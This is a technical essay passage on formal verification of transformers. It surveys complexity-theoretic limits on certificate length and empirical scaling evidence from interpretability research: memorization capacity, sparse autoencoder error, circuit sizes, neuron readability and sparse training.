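Complexity theorists classify such problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A "polynomial" amount of either is at most a fixed power of the length of the problem's description.

| Class | Problems it contains |
|---|---|
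| P | A computer can find the answer in polynomial time |
| NP | Every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time |
| coNP | Every "no" answer has such a certificate |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory is enough to find the answer, however long it takes |
| NEXP | Every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in exponential time |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory is enough to find the answer |

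Whether a puzzle has a solution is typically an NP question, because the solution is the certificate. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time, which makes it one of the hardest in the class.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that deciding whether a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same inputs is also EXPSPACE-complete, and we would have to do this to prove that a simplified network behaves exactly like the original.

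### A counter built from attention

The proof uses a small network to check the record of a huge computation. In the simplest version, an acceptable input looks like this:

$$0000\,a\,\#\;0001\,b\,\#\;0010\,a\,\#\;\cdots\;1111\,c\,\#$$

Each block contains a binary number, a letter and a separator. At every separator, an attention head attends to the previous separator, and the network checks that the number has gone up by one. The network accepts the input only if the numbers run from all zeros to all ones. With $m$ bits, the shortest accepted input has $2^m$ blocks, although the network needs only a few values per bit for the check.

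The full construction arranges the blocks in rows. The binary number now gives the column, and it returns to zero at the start of each row. Another head finds the block in the same column of the previous row. It scores each earlier block by the number of bits where the two column numbers agree. Blocks in the same column score highest, and the tie-breaking rule picks the most recent one. By comparing $m$ bits, the head finds the right block among $2^m$ columns.

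The network can therefore compare each block with its neighbors in the row and column. This lets it check the record of a computation in which each row lists the contents of a memory with $2^m$ cells at one moment. It accepts the records of successful runs and nothing else. Any question that a computer can settle with exponential memory thus becomes a question about whether some transformer accepts any input.

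Bergsträßer and colleagues make the shortest accepted input extremely long by having the simulated computer use its $2^m$ cells as another binary counter. Counting from all zeros to all ones takes at least $2^{2^m}$ steps, and the record must contain a row for each step.

| Bits $m$ | Cells, $2^m$ | Minimum number of rows, $2^{2^m}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
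| 10 | 1,024 | about $10^{308}$ |

The network's size grows only as a power of $m$. The construction also works with fixed-precision whole numbers, so it doesn't rely on storing unlimited information in a single activation.

### From hard problems to long certificates

Some true claims of the form "this network accepts nothing" have no certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. If they all did, the problem of recognizing such networks would be in NP, and a computer could solve it with polynomial memory by trying every possible certificate in turn and reusing the same memory. Since the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, polynomial memory would then be enough for every problem in EXPSPACE. The space hierarchy theorem rules this out, because it shows that exponential memory can solve problems that polynomial memory can't.

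This means that no method of proof can give every transformer a model-sized certificate. The result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. In the proof template of Gross and colleagues, every polynomial-time computation $C$, even one given hints from an earlier search, must therefore return less than 100% for some network that correctly rejects every input.

The same argument gives a stronger lower limit. If $N$ is the network's size, there is a constant $c > 0$ such that some networks need certificates of length at least

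$$2^{N^c}.$$

If shorter certificates always existed, a computer could search through them with less memory than the hierarchy theorem allows. For these networks, the ratio of certificate length to model size grows without limit. Certificates never need to be more than doubly exponential in length, because the record of solving the problem with exponential memory is itself a certificate of at most that length. Whether exponential length is always enough is unknown. If it were, NEXP and EXPSPACE would be the same class, which is an open question.

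A certificate can be short even when the shortest input the network accepts is very long. The counting sequence in the example is easy to describe, and a short argument about the construction proves that the network accepts it. The general problem is hard because the same few attention heads can check any computation that fits in exponential memory.

Translating a transformer into a form that is easier to analyze, such as a finite automaton (a diagram of states connected by arrows), doesn't avoid the difficulty. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that an equivalent automaton can be doubly exponentially larger than the transformer, in which case writing it down would take too long.

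For some other models of attention, certificates may not exist. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves this for hard attention that averages over tied positions. If precision can grow with the logarithm of the input length, no algorithm can always decide whether such a network accepts any input. Some true claims that a network accepts nothing therefore have no certificate of any length. If every such claim had one, a computer could decide every case by searching for an accepted input and a certificate in parallel, since one of the searches would always succeed.

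### With a fixed context length

A deployed model has a limited context length $n$, so enumeration is finite and every true claim has a certificate. The doubly exponential counter is also no longer relevant, because even with five bits its record has billions of rows, more than any current context window can hold.

Sälzer and colleagues show that deciding whether a network accepts at least one input of up to $n$ tokens is NP-complete when difficulty is measured relative to $n$. This measure is natural because reading an input of $n$ tokens already takes $n$ steps. Measured relative to the number of digits in $n$, the problem is NEXP-complete, because a few digits can specify a very long input. For example, a context length of a million tokens takes only seven digits to write.

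Their proof uses a four-layer network that checks solutions to a tiling puzzle. The puzzle specifies which tiles may be next to each other, and the input lists the tiles of a proposed solution. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbors, and the fourth combines the results. The network accepts some input exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

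If a network accepts some input, that input is a short certificate of the fact, because a checker can confirm it by running the network once. No comparable certificate is known for the claim that a network accepts nothing. If every true claim of this kind had a polynomial-length certificate, NP and coNP would be equal. Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

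Even if they do differ, certificates could be far shorter than enumeration. With a vocabulary of size $v$ and a context length of $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ tokens, a certificate of length $v^{\sqrt{n}}$ would be shorter than enumeration by a factor of about $v^{999{,}000}$. Checking it would still take $v^{1{,}000}$ steps, which is not feasible.

These results concern claims that allow no exceptions. Average accuracy may be much easier to certify. Random sampling estimates it efficiently, and many theorists expect that efficient randomized algorithms always have efficient deterministic counterparts. If so, a deterministic computation of polynomial length could bound any network's average accuracy to within one percentage point at a fixed context length. That computation could be larger than the model, and it could miss a failure that affects one input in a trillion.

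### How long test inputs must be

Another way to handle unlimited input lengths is to prove that if a trained network agrees with a simple reference network on every input up to some threshold length, it also agrees on all longer inputs. Testing every input up to the threshold would then certify the network's behavior at every length. Researchers study such thresholds to understand length generalization, the ability of a network trained on short inputs to handle longer ones.

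Whether a threshold can be computed depends on the precision of attention. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no computable threshold exists for transformers that round their activations to a fixed number of bits but do not round inside attention. This holds even for transformers with two layers. Such networks can count symbols without limit, so they can check whether the numbers of different symbols in the input solve an equation such as $xy = z$. A computable threshold would give a method for deciding whether any given system of such equations has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists.

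If attention also rounds to a fixed number of bits, a threshold exists, and it grows exponentially with the precision, width and depth. Yang and colleagues show that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. A one-layer network with $p$ bits of precision can accept exactly the inputs that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter "a". On all shorter inputs, it agrees with a network that rejects everything. With $p = 20$ and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's context length of exactly $2^{20}$ tokens, it would accept only the input consisting entirely of "a".

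Tests would have to include that one input, but a certificate can use the weights, where the threshold of $2^{20}$ may be easy to find. So the need for long test inputs does not imply that certificates must be long.

C-RASP$_+$ is a small programming language that can express the same tasks as transformers that round everywhere. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two C-RASP$_+$ programs differ, some input that reveals the difference has a description of polynomial length, such as "repeat 'a' $2^{20}$ times", even if the input itself is exponentially long. Deciding whether a program accepts anything is therefore only NP-complete, even without a limit on input length. Short certificates for every "accepts nothing" claim would again require NP = coNP. These lengths are relative to the size of the program, however, and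 Yang and colleagues' translation can produce a program exponentially larger than the original transformer.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) gives a formula directly in terms of the network's dimensions, for softmax transformers with fixed precision and no position encodings. In such a network, reading another token can add a new kind of information to memory but can't remove any. The combined state of two networks therefore changes only a limited number of times, however long the input is. If the two networks disagree on some input, deleting the tokens that don't change this state leaves a short input on which they still disagree.

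Let both networks have $h$ layers, width $d$ and attention heads of width $d_h$. Let $F$ be the number of different values that an activation can take, and $r$ a constant that depends on the number format. The threshold is then the smaller of

$$2r\,h\,d\,F^{\,d_h+1} + 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \binom{rh + v}{v}.$$

For 8-bit numbers and heads of width 128, the first expression exceeds $10^{310}$. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers and vocabulary of 129,280 tokens, the second is about $10^{228}$ even if $r$ is 1. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their constants are too large for realistic predictions. The true threshold could be much lower, since they prove only that the limit on state changes must grow at least linearly with $h$ and with $F$.

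They also prove an average-case version. If two networks disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random inputs up to a length of roughly $v$ times the threshold, they disagree on less than $3\varepsilon$ of random inputs up to any greater length. This version doesn't require testing every input, but it allows rare disagreements.

*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gives an explicit threshold for approximate agreement for one-layer transformers. The proof replaces a long input with a short one that has nearly the same proportions of the tokens that receive attention, much as the Max-of-K proof reduces many complicated sequences to a few simple ones. The threshold is proportional to the larger of two terms. One contains the sixth power of the vocabulary size, which is about $5 \times 10^{30}$ for 129,280 tokens. The other is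 $2^{p/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, so networks with nearly tied scores need very long tests.

Izzo and colleagues also derive a threshold for two layers with exact arithmetic. Their result is compatible with the impossibility result of Yang and colleagues because they assume that small changes in a layer's input cause only limited changes in its output. The networks in the impossibility proof appear to need abrupt changes.

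### How far the worst case applies to trained networks

Unique hard attention differs from the softmax attention in language models. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), an earlier paper on the same kind of idealized network, excludes softmax attention from its results. According to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), softmax attention can count, while hard attention that always picks the first of several tied positions can't tell which of two symbols is more common.

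The counter depends on such details. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the problem drops from EXPSPACE-complete to NEXP if every head can look only backwards and picks the first matching position instead of the most recent. Results by Yang and colleagues imply that if a softmax transformer rounds everywhere and has no position encodings, its shortest accepted input is at most exponentially long, so it can't contain the doubly exponential counter either. Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly such networks can describe a task.

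Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about typical cases. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, tested automatic verification on C-RASP, a more expressive relative of C-RASP$_+$. No algorithm can verify every C-RASP program, but their tool took at most 300 seconds per benchmark to construct a program from examples and verify it. The benchmarks come from earlier research and include recognizing balanced parentheses. Because the tool learns its programs from examples of inputs and answers, its proofs apply to a program that does the same task as a transformer, not to the transformer itself. Certifying the transformer would still require connecting the program to the weights.

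An optimist can reply that training would never produce a doubly exponential counter, because it selects networks that generalize, and these presumably use simple, regular algorithms with short proofs. Henry and colleagues provide some support for this. They analyze an idealized learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples, which favors functions that many different settings of the weights can produce. The number of examples this learner needs depends partly on the size of a network that can represent the task, and it grows more slowly with the size of the trained network than in the standard analysis. In their experiments with ordinary training, harder tasks required more and longer examples, while the trained network's size made relatively little difference to the number or length needed.

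No one has proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, finds networks with short certificates. Henry and colleagues call their idealized learner an imperfect proxy for gradient descent. Because training dynamics are so hard to analyze, Yang and colleagues leave them out and assume a learner that perfectly fits all inputs up to a given length.

Length generalization is also incomplete in practice. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalized from a length of 50 to 150, or from 40 to 500, but performance always fell when inputs were long enough. The networks were large enough to represent a perfect solution, but training didn't find it. Zetzsche and colleagues discuss the task of recognizing inputs with an even number of "a"s, where that number has a fixed maximum. A transformer can represent a solution that works at every input length, but trained transformers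 fail to generalize even when the maximum is around 50.

A network that generalizes perfectly can also have properties that are hard to prove. The four-layer network of Sälzer and colleagues accepts every correct solution to its puzzle and nothing else, as intended. There may be a short proof of this based on what each layer does. If the puzzle has no solution, the network accepts nothing, but proving that requires proving that the puzzle is unsolvable. If a language model learned to check solutions to hard problems, a certificate that it never approves any proposed solution to a particular problem could be very long, even if researchers fully understood how the model works.

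## How much unstructured content larger trained networks hold

Training produces unstructured content, meaning computation for which nobody knows a description shorter than the weights or the list of cases, though it may never produce the worst cases constructed in complexity theory. Stored facts lengthen a certificate roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while irregular interactions between features can lengthen it exponentially. Measurements of storage are fairly consistent and show linear growth. The evidence on interactions is more mixed, and most of it concerns average behavior on typical text, which is not enough for a certificate.

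### Facts and interactions

Suppose a network stores the phone extensions of 1,000 employees. Someone who knows 999 of them still can't predict the last one, so a proof that every answer is right needs 1,000 checks. In general, a table of $m$ such facts needs $m$ checks. Doubling the number of employees doubles the number of checks, but it also roughly doubles the number of parameters needed, so the proof's length relative to the model stays about the same.

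Suppose a network answers "yes" or "no" depending on $n$ yes/no features, and a coin flip decided the right answer for each combination of features. The right answer for one combination gives no information about the others, so the certificate needs a separate check for each of the $2^n$ combinations. That is 1,024 checks for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40.

But a network can hold such a function only if it has room for all $2^n$ coin flips. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a published estimate of storage capacity, the 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro can store the coin flips for at most 42 features. Interactions that are arbitrary in this sense are a large table of facts that must fit in the network, so the number of checks can't grow much faster than the model.

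Exponentially long proofs are a bigger risk when a small computation thoroughly mixes many features. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input with a short program. If no 256-bit input produces a particular output, nobody knows a proof of this that is much shorter than trying all $2^{256}$ inputs. A network could compute the function with relatively few parameters, so measuring how many bits the network stores wouldn't reveal the problem.

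Even facts can take a lot of computation to verify if each check involves the whole network. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro stores 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter and each fact takes up 40 bits, it would hold 80 billion facts. Running the network once per fact, with 49 billion active parameters, would take about $4 \times 10^{21}$ multiplications, or more than two billion per parameter. A model-sized certificate would have to check each fact by reading only a few weights.

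Trained networks seem to spread facts across many neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, found that corrupting a single fact usually requires altering many neurons. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. But a certificate has to account for every neuron that contributes, and for the noise that facts add to each other when they share neurons.

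### Storage capacity grows linearly

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity by training transformers on sequences of random tokens. Random data contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The team calculated how much a model had memorized by taking the known information content of its dataset and subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the trained model's help. This amount rose with dataset size until it leveled off at the model's capacity.

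Models trained with 16-bit numbers had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter, and models trained with 32-bit numbers averaged 3.83. Doubling the precision raised capacity by about 9%. The models in the table range from 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, and their capacities range from 2.9 to 4.2 bits per parameter, with no consistent trend by size.

Other experiments also show that capacity grows linearly with the number of parameters, though the amount each parameter holds depends on the kind of data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained networks on random labels and found a capacity of about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that earlier work with synthetic facts found about 2 bits per parameter. It also cites an estimate that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

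If networks fill this capacity with facts that matter to the claim, the certificate must at best grow in proportion to the model. Some claims may not require checking the facts. For example, the claim that a network always gives a four-digit answer when asked for a phone extension doesn't depend on who has which number, so a single bound might cover the whole table.

Capacity is also only an upper limit on what a network has memorized. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized individual samples until they reached capacity. With more data, memorization of specific samples declined and the models began to learn general patterns instead. Knowing a large language model's capacity is therefore not enough to determine how much of it holds arbitrary facts.

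### Larger models are easier to compress

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that the amount of information in a model grows more slowly than its parameter count. They studied the Pythia models at the point in training when each had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best performance for a fixed amount of training compute.

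Some of their evidence comes from quantization, which means rounding the weights so that each takes fewer bits. When they rounded the weights to 4 bits, the loss increased less in larger models. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it didn't quantize properly. They also note that the effect isn't very pronounced with their method, and that other researchers have seen a stronger one with better methods.

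The other part estimates how much information the weights gained from the training data. Imagine a sender who transmits the training data to a receiver, while both train identical copies of the model on what has been sent so far. The total length of the message is the sum of the model's losses at each step of training. If the receiver had the finished model from the start, the message would be shorter. The difference is an estimate of the information in the finished model, and Finzi and colleagues fitted it as

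$$6 \times 10^5 \cdot N^{0.5 \pm 0.1}$$

bits for $N$ parameters. For the Pythia models, this is more than the 4 bits per parameter that simple rounding needs. But since it grows only with the square root of $N$, the two estimates should cross somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. At a trillion parameters, the formula gives 0.6 bits per parameter. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion.

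This is consistent with the linear growth in capacity. Morris and colleagues measured how much a network can store when trained on pure noise, while Finzi and colleagues estimated how much it learns from real text. Together, the results suggest that larger models trained in this way leave more of their capacity unused.

Finzi and colleagues then use compressibility to prove a generalization bound, a limit on how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Let $D$ be the number of training tokens, $v$ the vocabulary size and $b$ the number of bits per weight after rounding. Leaving out a negligible term, the complexity of the model is $C = b \ln 2 \cdot N/D$. The bound is

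$$\text{loss on new tokens} \le \text{training loss} + C \ln v + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantization gap},$$

where $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantization gap is the increase in loss from rounding. In the paper's example with 3-bit weights, the four added terms come to about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1. They add up to 1.8 on a scale where the training loss is about 2 and random guessing scores about 11, so the bound is far from vacuous.

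The bound gets tighter with scale because $\Sigma$ and the quantization gap shrink. The two largest terms, $C \ln v$ and $\sqrt{2C}$, stay the same if the bits per weight and the ratio of parameters to data don't change. They fall only if larger models need fewer bits per parameter.

Unlike a certificate, such a bound has a small chance of being false for the model at hand, because it holds with 99% probability over the random draw of the training data. It also applies to a rounded version of the model whose predictions have been mixed with a little random guessing. It covers only the average loss on new tokens that follow the contexts in the training data, so, like an estimate based on independence, it can't rule out a harmful response to one rare input.

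The compressibility result affects certificate length only by limiting stored content. A network with fewer bits per parameter can store fewer arbitrary facts for its size, so less of the certificate has to consist of checking them one by one. The result doesn't limit how complex the network's interactions can be, since a hash function has complex interactions and also takes few bits to write down.

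### What feature dictionaries leave out

Feature dictionaries show more directly which part of a network an explanation fails to capture. A sparse autoencoder, a simpler relative of the crosscoder, reconstructs the activations at a single layer. In a certificate, its reconstruction error becomes part of the residue.

The usual scores understate this error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction can account for almost all the variance in a model's activations. Autoencoders reconstruct this direction nearly perfectly, which hides their errors elsewhere. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. With 64 active features, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33% across the models tested.

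Variance is a squared quantity, so the errors themselves are larger than these percentages. If 12% of the variance is unexplained, the typical error is about 35% as large as the signal. If 33% is unexplained, it is about 57% as large. An error that large at one layer is hard for a proof to bound through dozens more. These figures are averages over ordinary text, so the worst case over all inputs can only be greater.

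OpenAI researchers studied the effect of scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error also falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. For GPT-4, their fitted formula includes a term that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. With $k$ active features, this term is about

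$$0.27\,k^{-0.085},$$

or 0.19 for 64 active features and 0.16 for 512. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) describes it as variance that no dictionary can capture at the given number of active features. Halving it would take about 3,500 times as many active features, far outside the range where the formula applies.

The loss in performance can be large too. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model typically made it no better than a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) accompanies dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, which allow a comparison within a single model family.

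These results are discouraging for certificates built from dictionaries, because the residue a dictionary leaves appears to get harder to remove as models grow. But that residue may still have structure. In the modular addition networks, a formula based on circles succeeded where a description based on separate features had failed.

### How circuits change with size

Researchers also measure the size of circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to perform a particular task. If circuits grew more slowly than networks, certificates for individual behaviors might become shorter relative to the model.

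*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits consist of connections between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. They contain 29% to 32% of all connections in the smallest model, but only 2.5% to 3.2% in the largest.

The number of connections in the circuit still rises with model size. The smallest model has 54 heads and MLP blocks and the largest has 408. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of that count, so a circuit that uses a tenfold smaller share of them still has about five times as many connections. The parameter count grew 20-fold over the same range, so the circuit shrinks relative to the model. But each connection joins two large blocks, and a certificate would have to cover what happens inside them.

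Repeated searches in the same model found different circuits that did the same job. A core shared by most of these circuits preserved at least 99% of the performance in all but the smallest model. A certificate needs only one explanation, so it can use the shortest. But networks may have redundant routes for the same computation, and a proof based on one route must still show that the others can't change the answer.

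Circuit size also depends on what counts as a part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of autoencoder features are about ten times smaller than circuits made of neurons in Gemma-2-2B. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. A smaller circuit of features doesn't necessarily mean a shorter certificate, because the proof must also bound the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Neurons have no such error because they are part of the network.

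### Are individual neurons understandable?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that neurons are easier to understand than the field had assumed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons that seem to respond to a mixture of unrelated things started with one thing and gradually came to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The common view had been that networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so each neuron responds to an arbitrary mixture of unrelated things.

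Cammarata examined each neuron in two halves, its positive activations and its negative activations. In Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of these halves have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, but calls the overall view a working hypothesis. In a series of image models spanning a 300-fold range in size, neurons were readable at every scale. Smaller models had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars.

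Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, does the same thing for two unrelated facts by promoting the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

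Most of this evidence concerns whether a person can understand a neuron, which affects how hard a certificate is to find more than how long it is. In a network with a million neurons, and so two million halves, 2% to 4% of the halves would be 40,000 to 80,000 without an explanation. A certificate would have to include a computation of their effects or use worst-case bounds on them. The understood neurons also need bounds that hold on every input, because "has one main job" describes typical activations, and weak or unusual ones could matter in a proof.

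*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports measurements closer to what a certificate needs. Given a short description of a neuron in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from a random one with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron with a simulation based on the description restored 73% of the performance that could be recovered after removing the neuron. The description is useful, but its errors would have to go into the residue.

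The team also set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert blocks to zero for each token, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. This is relevant to certificate length because it shows how few terms matter for a typical prediction, but it is a result for one model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with the same limit of 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which use all their weights for every token, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number needed per token rose in every family, from about 14,000 to 286,000 in Gemma 3.

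The first two numerical columns of the following table come from inneratom-ai's model sizes and neuron counts. The last column is the square of the growth in neurons, which shows how the number of pairs of active neurons would grow.

| Family | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons per token | Growth in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 100-fold | 20.5-fold | 420-fold |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23-fold | 6.1-fold | 37-fold |
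| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 7-fold | 2.3-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 4-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold |

If a certificate could handle each active neuron separately, its work per token would grow more slowly than the model in all four families. If it had to check pairs of active neurons, the work would grow faster than the model in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 and more slowly in OLMo and Granite. These measurements therefore don't settle which grows faster, because that depends on whether neurons interact.

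The neurons left out also matter, and they number about 23,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about a million in the largest. If their effects are independent and similar in size, the worst case is about 150 times the typical case in the small model and 1,000 times in the large one. Their total effect on average loss is the same in both models, but it is harder to prove for the large one that this effect stays small on every input.

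The choice of inputs affects all these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, LessWrong, 2026) argues, in reply to Goodfire, that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problematic behavior in unexpected situations, so claims about it depend on which prompts researchers study. This objection is even stronger for certificates, which have to hold for every input the theorem covers, not just those in the test set.

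Anthropic's interpretability team now puts less effort into explaining networks completely. The team had long aimed to decompose networks into understandable parts, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that its priorities had shifted substantially towards safety work with near- or medium-term benefits.

### Training for sparse weights

If ordinary training leaves too much in a model that is hard to certify, developers could modify the model to make it easier to certify. The theorem would then cover only the modified model, so this helps only if that model is good enough to use.

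In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform the task, removing parts of the model by fixing each at its average activation.

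At the same performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary dense models. One circuit, which closes a string of text with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

Sparse weights reduce the number of cases that a proof has to cover at each neuron. If only one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a neuron with 2,000 possible inputs uses about two of them. If each input were either on or off, that would leave 4 combinations instead of $2^{2{,}000}$. The combinations can still multiply across layers. If every neuron takes input from two others, its value depends on up to 4 neurons two layers back and up to 1,024 ten layers back.

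When Gao and colleagues made the network wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, the model performed better and its circuits got smaller. Of the findings on scale, this one most directly suggests that a certificate whose length depends mainly on the nonzero weights could stay about as long while the model improves.

But these circuits do not prove how the network behaves. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Fixing everything outside the circuit at its average value shows that the other connections matter little on typical inputs, but a proof would have to allow for their worst-case values. In the circuit that tracks nested lists, six channels have 283 connections.

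That circuit estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did give wrong answers on such lists. Similarly capable dense models made the same mistake. A certificate for all inputs would have to include these failures, even though the circuit performs well on the test cases.

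The method has not reached large models. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models with the same capability. The OpenAI team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, and suggests building interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3 instead.

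Researchers have trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In early tests, changing a feature in the sparse model and translating the change had the expected effect on the dense model. A certificate for the sparse model wouldn't automatically apply to the dense one. Extending it would also require a bound on every translation error.

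Follow-up work has mostly addressed readability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models individually, far more than in dense models. This could make a proof easier to find, but it doesn't make the proof faster to check.

### Other ways to change the model

Limiting the number of active neurons may reduce a model's performance less than removing weights does. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on children's stories, allowing only the $K$ most active neurons in each MLP layer to contribute. Their main model had 8,192 neurons per layer, with 8 active at a time, and matched the performance of a dense model with an eighth as many neurons. For 14 of 15 additional prompts, they found a circuit of at most 50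 neurons that reproduced at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its prediction. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

Across 35 models, reducing active neurons from 64 to 8 without changing performance required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total. This is much better than needing 100 to 1,000 times the compute, but the models are tiny. The sparse layer has about 34 million pairs of neurons, or eight for each of its weights, so a certificate that checked every pair would still be longer than the model.

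When Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP to imitate the sparse one, each ordinary neuron mixed the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. This fits the older view that limited space forces networks to mix concepts, although an MLP trained to imitate another may differ from one that learns directly from text.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that interpretability improves with scale in the company's specially built models. Guide Labs labels its training data with more than 33,000 concepts and adds a module just before the output that splits the network's representation into known concepts, newly discovered concepts and a residual. As training compute increased a thousandfold, the module detected concepts more accurately, separated known and discovered concepts better and accounted for a larger part of each prediction. The concepts also matched their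 human labels more closely.

As more of the prediction passes through concepts, the residual at the output shrinks, which matters for certificates. The last step is linear, so a proof can add up the contributions exactly. But the transformer that produces the concepts is still a deep nonlinear network, and the company's measures don't show whether its computation gets easier to bound, or what happens in models without the special module.

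Gross also proposed fine-tuning the residue away. Researchers would have to measure success by the certified bound as well as the model's answers. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A certificate computed from the weights would have to account for hidden content, so the bound would stay loose until fine-tuning removed that content.

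Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their weights for each token, but a proof that holds for all inputs must cover every expert that some input could activate. If each layer activates 8 of 256 experts, there are about $4 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations per layer. Because the experts' outputs are added together, a proof could bound each expert separately instead of checking every combination, as long as it can show which inputs activate which experts.

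That choice makes errors harder to bound, because when two experts are nearly tied, a tiny error in the activations can switch the network from one to the other and change the output abruptly. No fixed factor $\lambda$ then limits how much the layer can amplify a difference in its inputs, so a proof has to treat inputs near a tie as separate cases or allow for either expert. The same applies to the models of Korznikov and colleagues, where neurons compete for a fixed number of places.

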